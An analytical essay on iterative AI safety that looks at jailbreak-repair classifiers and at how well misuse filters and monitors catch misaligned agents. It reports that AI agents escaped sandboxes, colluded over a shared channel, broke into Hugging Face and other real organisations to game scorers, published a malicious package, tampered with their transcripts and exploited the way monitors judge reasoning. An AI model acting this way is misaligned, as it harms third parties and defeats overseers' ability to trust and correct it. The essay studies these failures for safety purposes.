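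The most detailed plan for making AI safe by trial and error is in *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman. A developer trains a model and audits it with several largely independent methods. If a warning sign appears, the developer looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier stage of training and tries again. The developer also keeps monitoring the model after release. Bowman accepts that this approach largely gives up on principled, high-confidence arguments for safety. He bets that misalignment is easier to detect than to understand, at least in systems about as capable as a human expert.

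Jan Leike has made a similar bet for longer. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours on its podcast that researchers finally had an approach to alignment "that we can actually iterate on". In January 2026, by then at Anthropic, he published *Alignment is not solved* (2026), whose subtitle adds that it increasingly looks solvable. His main evidence is automated auditing, in which one model puts the model under test into a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and another model judges how it behaves. Scores improved markedly over six months of 2025, from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best measure available.

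None of these writers cites jailbreak robustness as grounds for optimism about alignment. OpenAI includes resistance to hostile inputs among several layers of defence, but it expects the next system to be manageable because progress has been gradual. Leike comes closest when he remarks that automated red teaming can measure progress on control, meaning methods that limit the damage an untrustworthy model could do. He does not mention the classifiers, although he co-wrote the 2026 classifier paper. Anyone who uses the classifiers as evidence for the wider strategy is therefore making an argument that these proponents have not made. The classifiers are still a useful test of that strategy, because few other developers have published counts of failures before and after a repair.

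### Seeing the failures

Jailbreaks are relatively easy to recognise because the harmful answer is text that the company can store and a grader can compare with what an unguarded model would have written. Anthropic also pays people to disclose their jailbreaking methods.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is one of the more worried participants in this debate, but in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) he agrees that iteration works when a person can read a transcript and tell whether something went wrong. The developer then has ground truth and can keep changing the system until the problem disappears. Hubinger thinks people can still check current models this way.

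The record mostly contains failures that somebody wanted to report, which weakens it as evidence for trial and correction. Someone who got past a filter to build a weapon would have every reason to keep quiet, and a filter that misses an attack raises no alarm. Some flaws certainly went unseen for a while. Anthropic's automated red-teaming system later found stronger attacks on the biology classifiers than months of paid human work had.

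A standard way to estimate how many flaws remain unseen is to compare the lists of two teams that searched independently. Suppose one team finds 10 flaws, the other finds 8, and 4 flaws are on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, so it probably finds about 40% of all flaws, and its 8 would then come from a total of about 20. Together the teams know of 14, which leaves about 6 that neither has found. If the lists hardly overlap, the estimated total is much larger.

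Anthropic has had both bounty participants and outside experts attack the same classifiers, but it hasn't published how many flaws both groups found. For the two-stage cascade, only the experts found universal jailbreaks, the worst kind of flaw.

A proponent can reply that testers don't need to find every flaw, only the ones that attackers would find. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Rapid Response* that monitoring gives a developer enough warning if most of the people who discover flaws mean well and use much the same methods as attackers. This is plausible when the attacker is a novice who copies a technique from a public forum, but less so when it is a government laboratory whose researchers could find attacks that no volunteer tries.

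A reader commented on Leike's essay that science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, and that this protection weakens when closely related models do all the work. The comment was about automated alignment research, but it also applies to the classifiers. Claude models wrote the training examples, supplied the classifiers, graded answers in the February 2025 challenge and sometimes played the attacker. If they share a blind spot, the training data will lack a certain kind of attack, and the grader may not notice when that attack works. Human testers and government experts are the main protection against this, so there is good reason to keep paying for them even after the automated attacker has outperformed them.

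Hubinger's larger concern is systems that do things too complicated for people to check. Graders can mark an answer about weapons because experts already know what a correct one contains, but no one would know that for work beyond human understanding.

### Surviving them

Nobody has publicly linked any known jailbreak of the classifiers to an attack. According to Peng and colleagues, repairing jailbreaks quickly works well if each failure does little harm, or if an attacker needs a long series of exchanges with the jailbroken model, which gives the developer time to step in. They warn that relying on quick repair alone may be inadequate if a single harmful answer can directly cause substantial damage.

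No disaster followed the known failures, but this is very weak evidence about how dangerous such failures are, because testers found the published ones. Even a much more relevant record would leave the danger uncertain. Suppose that ten universal jailbreaks had reached people who wanted a weapon, and that none had led to a disaster. That record would still be compatible with a 26% chance of disaster per jailbreak, because at that rate ten jailbreaks in a row would pass without a disaster about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

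A successful weapons jailbreak could also be a failure that people cannot recover from, even if the model has no goals of its own. Patching the filter blocks later requests, but the attacker keeps the answers they already have. Someone could collect a complete set of instructions in a day, lose access the next morning and act on them a year later. If the weapon were biological and spread from person to person, the harm could become very large, and fixing the filter would not contain it.

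OpenAI has described a harmless case of the same difficulty. In 2026, it had a long-running model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, with instructions to post its results only on an internal channel. The model spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and published its method on the contest's public page. OpenAI could pause the model and quickly closed the submission, but it couldn't undo the publication. Other participants had already seen the submission, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

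Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the best-known argument that some failures leave no second chance. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he writes that failing on the "first really dangerous try" is fatal. He adds that ordinary science could solve alignment with 100 years and unlimited retries, but that nobody gets a retry after a powerful misaligned system has killed everyone.

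MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which expresses its author's own views, criticizes OpenAI's strategy of treating uncertainty as a reason to learn by deploying. The author replies that a scientist has no duty to run an experiment that will probably kill everyone, and that a company that thinks its product could kill everyone must show that it won't.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has objected that Yudkowsky often conflates the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing useful from experiments and failures before it. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second. A comment on the essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes Christiano's view that developers will learn a lot from such experiments and failures. Anthropic's bounties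 are a small example of this. Anthropic learned from four universal jailbreaks of the older classifiers that it had to judge an answer together with its question, and the people who found the jailbreaks reported them instead of building anything.

Developers can try to keep failures survivable by limiting who has access. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes the company's claim that its caution over GPT-2 belonged to an older way of thinking. According to Fortune, he argued that OpenAI was already practicing iterative deployment when it released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each step. On his account, caution is part of iterative deployment. OpenAI says that if risks become unacceptable, it may test models only in secure settings, restrict them to trusted users, or release tools the AI developed instead of the AI itself. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*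 (2023), it had already said it would significantly change its deployment plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted.

These options help most when the danger comes from customers, and less when testing is itself dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. But with chemical and biological weapons, failure in a closed test is still fairly safe, because the model only produces text and the testers choose what to do with it.

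### Whether a fix covers more than one attack

A developer who blocks only the exact jailbreaks that have been reported remains vulnerable to new variants. Peng and colleagues assumed that no defence would be perfectly robust, so they proposed that developers learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They tested this approach in *Rapid Response*.

The researchers took six known jailbreak techniques and gave the defender as little as one successful example of each. In a step they called proliferation, a language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each technique, aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers used these imitations and a set of harmless prompts to retrain Llama Guard 2, an openly available filter from Meta that checks what the user sends. The filter guarded three chat models, and the researchers adjusted its threshold so that it refused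 no more harmless prompts than before.

The team tested the retrained filter on new uses of the same six techniques and on altered versions that it had not been trained on. With one example per technique, the filter cut the success rate of the familiar techniques by 99.6% on average and of the altered versions by 93.6%. Much of the improvement came from training on imitations of the examples. When the team retrained the filter on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks across both test sets succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when it used all the imitations.

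How the team made the fix also mattered. Another method had a language model write pattern-matching rules that blocked text resembling the reported attack. After one example, these rules cut the familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but they did much worse than the retrained filter on the altered versions. Such rules match particular wording, while a retrained filter can learn more general features of the attack.

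An attacker who can keep trying may still succeed after a 93.6% reduction. If an altered attack had worked 40% of the time before the repair, it would work about 2.6% of the time afterwards, so the attacker would need about 39 attempts on average instead of 2 or 3. That is a serious obstacle if the developer closes accounts after a few suspicious requests, but a minor one if the attacker uses a script with many accounts.

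The larger weakness is that the team chose the altered versions in advance, as stand-ins for what attackers might do, so they didn't respond to the defence. A real attacker would probe the repaired filter and keep whatever got through. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people who know how the repair works might design attacks around it. Their result also depends on their assumption that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the event.

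Newer evidence is mixed. When Anthropic retrained a classifier on older attacks in 2025, the success rate of newer attacks fell by about 95%. This was a somewhat harder test because people wrote the newer attacks, and the team did not choose them as variants. However, testers at the UK AI Security Institute responded to each repair of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and kept finding universal jailbreaks for hacking. These results suggest that a fix usually blocks attacks similar to the one that prompted it, but that skilled people can still find different attacks that work.

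The exchange classifier is a more ambitious fix than training the old output filter on every disguise that testers had reported. Many of those disguises relied on the filter seeing the answer without the question, so Cunningham and colleagues gave the new classifier both. This change should also work against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as they depend on the same gap. The bounty results weakly support this.

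Repeated repair can also mislead a developer. Bowman warns that each round of catching a problem, changing the training and testing again selects slightly for models that pass the tests. A model may eventually pass because it is safe or because the tests miss its faults. He notes that the danger depends partly on how likely misalignment was to begin with. The table shows this relationship for hypothetical tests that catch 90% of badly misaligned models and pass all others, assuming the developer retrains from scratch until a model passes.

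| Training runs that produce a badly misaligned model | Runs that pass the tests | Passing models that are badly misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 1% |
| 50% | 55% | 9% |
| 90% | 19% | 47% |

In the last row, the developer needs about five attempts to get a pass, and the model that passes has almost a 50% chance of being dangerous, so repeated failure is a warning sign. Bowman thinks a developer with many good and varied tests might repeat the cycle thousands of times without weakening the tests much, but a handful of repeats could be too many if there are only two or three tests.

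Anthropic's classifiers are better protected against this problem than the models in the table, because the bounties bring in people who invent new attacks for each version. A fixed collection of old attacks doesn't protect against it, and Anthropic has used such collections to choose the classifiers' thresholds and weights.

### The race between attack and repair

Defenders have made clear progress so far. The UK institute's experts took minutes to break the older of two leading systems and hours to break the newer one. Defenders also have tools that improve with more computing power, such as larger classifiers. Peng and colleagues found that attack success was about 40% lower when the strongest model wrote the imitation jailbreaks than when the weakest did, although the improvement wasn't steady across models. This fits OpenAI's hope for safety methods that become more effective as models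 become more capable.

The history of the field is less encouraging. Peng and colleagues note that people have publicly broken even the strongest new defences for language models within hours of release. They also note that a decade of research and thousands of papers on image classifiers brought only limited progress against deliberately misleading inputs. OpenAI's main example of a method that scales is using AI-written critiques to help people find errors, but MIRI's author objects that this example dates from 2022. A year later, OpenAI announced that its existing alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence.

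Automation now helps both sides, since the institute and Anthropic have each built automated attackers. What matters for safety is how long a working jailbreak is available before the repair. Suppose that attackers need *T* days after each repair to find the next jailbreak, and that the developer needs *R* days to notice and repair it. The share of time during which a working jailbreak exists is then

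*R* / (*T* + *R*)

If attackers take 30 days to find a universal jailbreak and defenders take 5 days to repair it, a jailbreak is open for 5 days in every 35, or about 14% of the time. That is within the one day in five to ten that Anthropic expected for public universal jailbreaks in 2025. If automation cuts the search to 2 days and the repair still takes 5, the share rises to 71%. If the repair time also falls, to 1 day, the share is 33%, more than twice the original figure even though both sides have become faster. To keep the share at 14%, repair time has to fall in the same proportion as search time.

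These numbers are invented, and outsiders can't replace them with real ones because Anthropic hasn't published how long each live jailbreak lasted. Retraining is quick, so noticing the attack and deploying the repair probably take up most of *R*.

The formula leaves out one advantage that defenders have. Before release, they can run their own automated attacker with no query limits and full knowledge of the system, then fix what it finds. An outsider has to send suspicious requests through accounts that the company can close. This makes *T* longer for outsiders than for the company, if the company searches at least as hard as they do. This advantage gives no protection once a finished jailbreak is circulating, or for an openly downloadable model, because users can search for as long as they like and the developer can't fix their copies.

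### How much the next system resembles the last

Anthropic adapted the classifier method that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the 2025 demo to guard Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5, without starting again for each model. Cunningham and colleagues think that changing the guarded model mattered little.

The lessons carried over here because a constitution describes content, and instructions for making a nerve agent are the same whichever model writes them. The linear probe is less portable because it reads one model's activations. A new model needs a new probe, but Anthropic can train it on the same kind of examples. A developer who wants to correct a model's own goals has no comparable fixed target.

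OpenAI's account of its long-running model shows how a modest change can make lessons from earlier models insufficient. OpenAI's earlier controls judged one action at a time. The new model worked for hours or days and kept trying when something blocked it, and it sometimes took steps that each looked acceptable but together led to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI had to build a monitor that follows the whole sequence. The classifiers may face a similar problem if people use long-running models for laboratory work, because a filter that judges one exchange at a time could miss a harmful project spread over many.

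Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a much larger break. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide AI development into the time before an AI could get away with turning on people and the time after. Researchers can apply what they learn beforehand to the time after only by relying on a theory of how minds change as they become more capable, and nobody has tested that theory. Testing it properly would mean giving the AI a real chance to betray its makers.

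*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares this with the Mars Observer, a space probe that cost $813 million. Controllers lost contact with the probe after 330 days in space, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that a valve leaked fuel vapours into the feed lines during the flight, and the vapours exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew a lot about rockets, but they could not fully rehearse eleven months in a vacuum.

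OpenAI answers that AI has been improving steadily, so each new system is a short step from the last. MIRI's author replies that "continuous" progress is only predictable progress, which can still be very fast. OpenAI itself expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s. A participant in the discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* adds that gradual progress doesn't remove the difference between a failure that people can learn from and one that "kills the observer". This seems right, though small steps do make a timely warning more likely. They can't guarantee one, because the last step before a fatal one may look no different from earlier steps.

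Hubinger makes a more measured case, with numbers. At the start of 2024 he listed three ways training might produce a dangerously misaligned model, and he has since reviewed them.

- A model might become misaligned just from learning to predict text. He had put the risk of catastrophe at 5–10% and has lowered it to 1–5%, because nothing of the kind has appeared as models have grown.
- Later training might bring out a misaligned character that the model had picked up from its reading. He had put this at 10–15%. It has happened, but so far in forms that are easy to detect.
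- Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business for profit, might reward a model for seeking resources and power, and a model with such goals would have reason to hide them. He had put this at 20–25%, and it remains his main worry because developers had done little training of this kind.

He concludes that the successes so far come from the easy part of the problem. One would expect them at this stage whether alignment is about as hard as improving the steam engine, where engineers could learn from each breakdown, or as hard as the Apollo programme.

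Leike accepts that aligning a superintelligence is an unsolved problem, but argues that people don't have to solve it directly. They need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, and they can still read and understand that model's work. He expects such a model to come from a series of small improvements to current ones. Bowman takes a similar view, but says his method stops working once systems are far better than people at reasoning. He expects existing training methods to become less reliable at that point, and the systems may get around tests in ways no human would think of.

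Hubinger calls the plan very good but insufficient. Developers may have to solve some of the hard problems before they can trust the automated researcher at all, and they may have little time left when it arrives. The MIRI author thinks the plan could be fatal, because nobody knows how large the gap is between the ability to solve alignment and the ability to cause a catastrophe.

The first critical test of the classifiers would be the release of a model whose unguarded answers could take a novice through an entire weapons project. Each universal jailbreak would then be more dangerous than the earlier ones were. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether it was already such a model, so developers may not notice when failures become dangerous.

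## Does blocking misuse say anything about controlling a misaligned model?

Misuse requires a person who asks a model for help, but a misaligned model could cause harm with no malicious user involved. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists the two problems separately, with preventing dangerous use of its models under "Safeguards" and preventing the models themselves from causing harm under "Alignment".

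The classifiers belong to the first group, but some of the method also applies to controlling a misaligned model. In August 2026 Anthropic described a classifier it had built to block dangerous conduct by its own models. Most of the evidence that the weapons classifiers work does not apply to misalignment, because it depends on features of misuse that misalignment lacks.

### Why a filter might work on both

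An output classifier scores text without regard to why the model wrote it, so it would give instructions for a nerve agent the same score whether a jailbreak elicited them or the model wrote them to pursue its own goals. A filter against misuse therefore also guards against a misaligned model on the subjects the classifier's constitution covers.

Sharma and colleagues write that Anthropic can adapt the classifiers to new threats, including those "related to model misalignment", by updating the constitution. They mention this in passing in their introduction and report no experiment on it. The idea is still reasonable, since a constitution could list kinds of conduct instead of chemistry topics. For example, it might forbid switching off a monitoring tool but permit restarting one at the user's request.

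Compute is also less of an obstacle than it was. Monitoring for misalignment means checking everything a model does, because there may be no suspicious user to draw attention to the conversations that matter. Anthropic's 2026 system already checks all traffic for weapons content with little extra compute. A monitor that judges the model's conduct might need its larger classifier more often, and so use more compute.

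Actions are also easier to intercept than prose. A chat user reads an answer while the model writes it, but when a model works as an agent, running commands and using software by itself, its tool calls do nothing until the surrounding software carries them out. A filter can therefore examine the whole command first.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that detects in real time when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built it after discovering that its models had attacked real organisations, which it found out because OpenAI's models had done so first.

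### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a software flaw into a working attack. The models ran as agents in environments that OpenAI meant to isolate from the internet and from each other. OpenAI had switched off its production classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports in its technical account of the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of them. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found a shared channel for leaving each other messages and got onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

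OpenAI then let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spend six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents seem to have hoped to learn from Hugging Face's data how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined to help the others' research into cheating.

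No user had asked for any of this, and nobody had jailbroken the models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. The company's technical report treats the event as an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. That combination may have been rare, but OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved, and found that the model had probed off-limits infrastructure more often as training went on. In some cases it had earned reward by doing so.

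OpenAI reports that the classifiers on its public products would have flagged the agents' output as unsafe. This is probably true, but the agents were assigned to write attack code, so a filter against hacking would have flagged agents that did exactly what OpenAI asked as well as those that attacked Hugging Face.

Two other production measures are closer to a defence against misalignment. One is a model that reviews risky actions before they run. In OpenAI's experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The other is the standing instructions and software around Codex, OpenAI's coding product, which could cut the rate at which agents compromised off-limits infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and they test a failure it already knew about.

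A quicker response to earlier warnings might have mattered more than a working filter. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on those warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message channel and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the evaluation, but they advised that the run could continue. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

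When a weapons classifier flags an answer, the software blocks it automatically. In May and June, the warnings went to people who had to decide whether odd behaviour in a test was dangerous, and they underestimated the danger.

OpenAI has since restricted network access and extended its automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to training and evaluations. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company claims its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The pausing rule is probably the more important change, because the June alert reached staff and they let the tests continue. One of the outside investigators called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

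### Anthropic's own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. They ran without the classifiers that guard Anthropic's products.

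- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it.
- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it worked out that its target was real.

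Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The UK AI Security Institute separately reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests in which the institute had deliberately given it access.

Neither Anthropic nor the two affected organisations it could reach at first had noticed the activity at the time. Rep. Casar's office wrote to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

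After finding it, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts in a way that resembles the classifier cascade. A scan that used little compute picked out 9.2 million (1.9%) with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is good evidence that screening on this scale is feasible, but Anthropic searched after the incidents, when it already knew what to look for.

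In a follow-up assessment, Anthropic also tested which safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had disclosed in July.

| Safeguard | Its purpose | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking classifiers from Claude Fable 5 | Stop users from getting help with attacks | Would have blocked all three |
| Reviewer in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product | Stop an agent's dangerous actions | Would have blocked two, but mostly missed the research model |
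| Monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards | Find sabotage and extreme recklessness | Caught two, missed Mythos 5 |
| New real-time monitors | Block escapes from test environments | Caught them reliably |

The hacking classifiers were built to stop misuse, and their perfect score is not strong evidence that such filters also work against misalignment. The classifiers were detecting hacking, so they would also have stopped a model that stayed within the exercise. They all triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. When Anthropic scored the models' actions without the instructions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns, including many from before the model had reached the internet. Anthropic doesn't use the classifiers in these tests because they flag so much.

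A misuse filter can catch a misaligned model only when the model does something on the filter's forbidden list, so other misconduct would get through. In a simulated business, Fable 5 took part in price-fixing, which it had earlier described as unethical. An email agreeing on a price with a competitor contains nothing that a weapons or hacking filter is designed to detect.

The new real-time monitors did well on the incidents that prompted Anthropic to build them. This is a weak test for the same reason that replaying old jailbreaks is.

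### Harm that depends on the situation

Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in any context, but the harm in an AI agent's action often depends on facts outside the action. Opus 4.7's attack would have been appropriate against the fictional company, and programmers publish packages on PyPI every day. To judge such actions, a filter needs information about what the user authorised, who owns the affected system, and whether the exercise is real.

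A developer can specify some of what an agent is authorised to do. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 transcripts with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state in each prompt which targets and actions are allowed, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). A written scope also gives a monitor a standard for judging actions, much as a constitution does for a classifier. But nobody can write down every limit in advance for an agent that works on a customer's computers for hours.

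### The missing answer key

Anthropic could grade jailbreaks by comparing their answers with those of a helpful-only model, which showed what a fully successful attack would get. There is no comparable reference for misalignment, and Anthropic has interpreted the same transcripts in two ways. In July, it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models' reasoning described their targets as part of a simulation. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

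Anthropic revised its view after re-running the models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes with altered evidence. When Anthropic made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that received the same computer output without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

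The experiments also weakened the most hopeful finding from July, the research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had cited as a reason for cautious optimism. When Anthropic re-ran the model from that moment, the model backed off only about 5.5% of the time, or once in 18 attempts, so the original transcript alone would have been misleading.

The closest equivalent to a helpful-only model is one that its developer has misaligned on purpose. Anthropic trained an Opus model on 80 environments in which it could earn reward by cheating. The model attacked Hugging Face in 38% of runs of a simplified simulation, while the eight ordinary Claude models in the comparison never did. Without the cheating model, zero attacks could have meant that the test couldn't detect anything. The comparison shows that the test can detect misalignment caused by rewarded cheating, but not that it would detect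 misalignment with another cause.

### Who can play the attacker

A paid tester is a fair substitute for a criminal because the filter receives the same kind of text from both, so a jailbreak that works in a bounty will also work outside it if the system is the same. But a bounty hunter can't substitute for a misaligned model. Developers have to test the model itself, and its behaviour may depend on whether it treats the situation as real.

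Anthropic's simulated versions of the July exercises had this problem. Another model played the environment and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. In all of those runs, Mythos 5 correctly treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake in its reasoning.

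The simulation therefore can't distinguish a model that would behave well when the stakes are real from one that convinces itself they aren't. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 did the latter on PyPI. It also warns that the 82% is probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because the model simulating the environment was looking for failures.

### When the guarded model writes the record

A jailbreaker can disguise a request but can't edit Anthropic's logs, whereas an agent produces much of the record that a monitor reads. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to falsify that record. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its data showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had succeeded in altering parts of the record to show false output or a command other than the one that ran. All the examples METR found were small tests, and the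 agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer, not people.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two reports came out on the same day, and METR had not seen OpenAI's beforehand. OpenAI makes its claim in a discussion of the models' behavior in training, so the two statements may refer to different runs, but they conflict if the runs are the same.

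The agents were much less careful in their reasoning, where OpenAI describes them as highly explicit about their attempts to deceive. This helps explain why monitors that read a model's reasoning work as well as they do. But reading the reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic's monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that the environment was simulated.

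A monitor that is weaker than the model it watches may be especially prone to such errors. Small classifiers for weapons content could guard a larger Claude model, but they only had to recognise a fixed body of dangerous material. A monitor that judges whether a long series of actions is legitimate has to follow the work itself. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's most capable models, to search the transcripts for tampering, and found several cases that the model had missed. METR thinks the model missed them mainly because the tampering was complicated.

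Linear probes avoid part of this problem. They use the guarded model's own activations, so they don't need to match its ability. This works only if those activations are informative about the harm in question.

Developers also have to be careful about how they use a monitor's findings. Anthropic can safely train its weapons classifiers on every jailbreak that testers report. But if it trained a model to avoid setting off a monitor, the model might learn to escape notice without learning to behave better. Anthropic therefore modified the version of its new classifier that runs during training to avoid rewarding evasion. For the same reason, it tries not to train models on their written reasoning, although in 2026 it found that a fraction of its training runs had done so by accident.

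### Bans, copies and the cost of one miss

Anthropic can close a jailbreaker's account without affecting other users. But a misaligned tendency is part of the trained model, so every copy has it. METR looked at 533 agents that had already been using the message channel for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. The developer can only stop a model like this by withdrawing or retraining it.

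Anthropic has retrained a misaligned model. In February 2026, it noticed that Mythos Preview was gaming its training, partly by writing notes to a reviewer it hadn't been told about. Anthropic rolled the training back three days, changed the training environments and resumed. Bowman's proposal for making AI safe by trial and error works the same way. The change may well have removed that behaviour, but Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, did worse than any other Claude model in the simulated hacking exercise.

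A developer can put its own model, but not a criminal, through the same situation as often as it likes, changing one fact and comparing what the model does, as Anthropic did with the July transcripts.

The two problems also differ in how much harm a single miss can do. A weapons filter can miss some of a novice's questions and still help, but an agent may need only one action to cause harm. Mythos 5's package was available for about an hour, and one of the systems that ran it belonged to a security company. The model then used the company's credentials to get further into the company's infrastructure.

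However, each of Anthropic's runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which would have given a monitor many chances to catch the model. If a monitor flags 40% of turns and one flag ends the session, the chance that ten turns in a row pass unflagged is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, assuming the turns are independent. But if the monitor treats the environment as a simulation early on, it may leave every later turn unflagged for the same reason, and the extra turns would add little protection.

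### Whether developers can correct the model

Blocking an action doesn't remove a model's tendency to attempt it. To look for evidence that developers can remove that tendency, Anthropic ran eight of its models through two kinds of simulation. The first was the hacking exercise, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. The second was a set of ordinary programming tasks that a model couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it worked in. The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest.

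| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to leave the sandbox became much rarer in newer models, except Mythos 5. The hacking exercise shows no such trend, since Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 but somewhat worse than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic suspects that it improved the newer models by removing training environments that rewarded cheating and by adding alignment training. It found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. It could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, so it can't be sure it has removed the cause.

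Outside tests have also had mixed results. The UK's AISI published alignment evaluations of three Claude models in November 2025. In April 2026 it described its tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In July it reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

In September, the institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks reach victims through software or services they rely on. OpenAI may have done much of Astra's training before it could apply the lessons from July.

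The Next Web reports that Anthropic has also raised its own estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings, from very low in February to low in its August risk report. Anthropic kept working on its weapons classifiers over the same months, and progress on misuse evidently did not prevent the misalignment problem from getting worse.

The most systematic attempt to correct misalignment is a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which Claude did the research. Claude worked on ten kinds of failure one at a time, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each, it searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model, tested it and tried again. Anthropic scored the results by the share of the safety gap closed:

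share closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model scored 40 out of 100 on honesty and training raised this to 91, training would have closed 51/60, or 85%, of the gap to a perfect score. Anthropic rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. It also barred Claude from passing its own alignment on to the other model, and had a monitoring agent read each method before Claude tried it.

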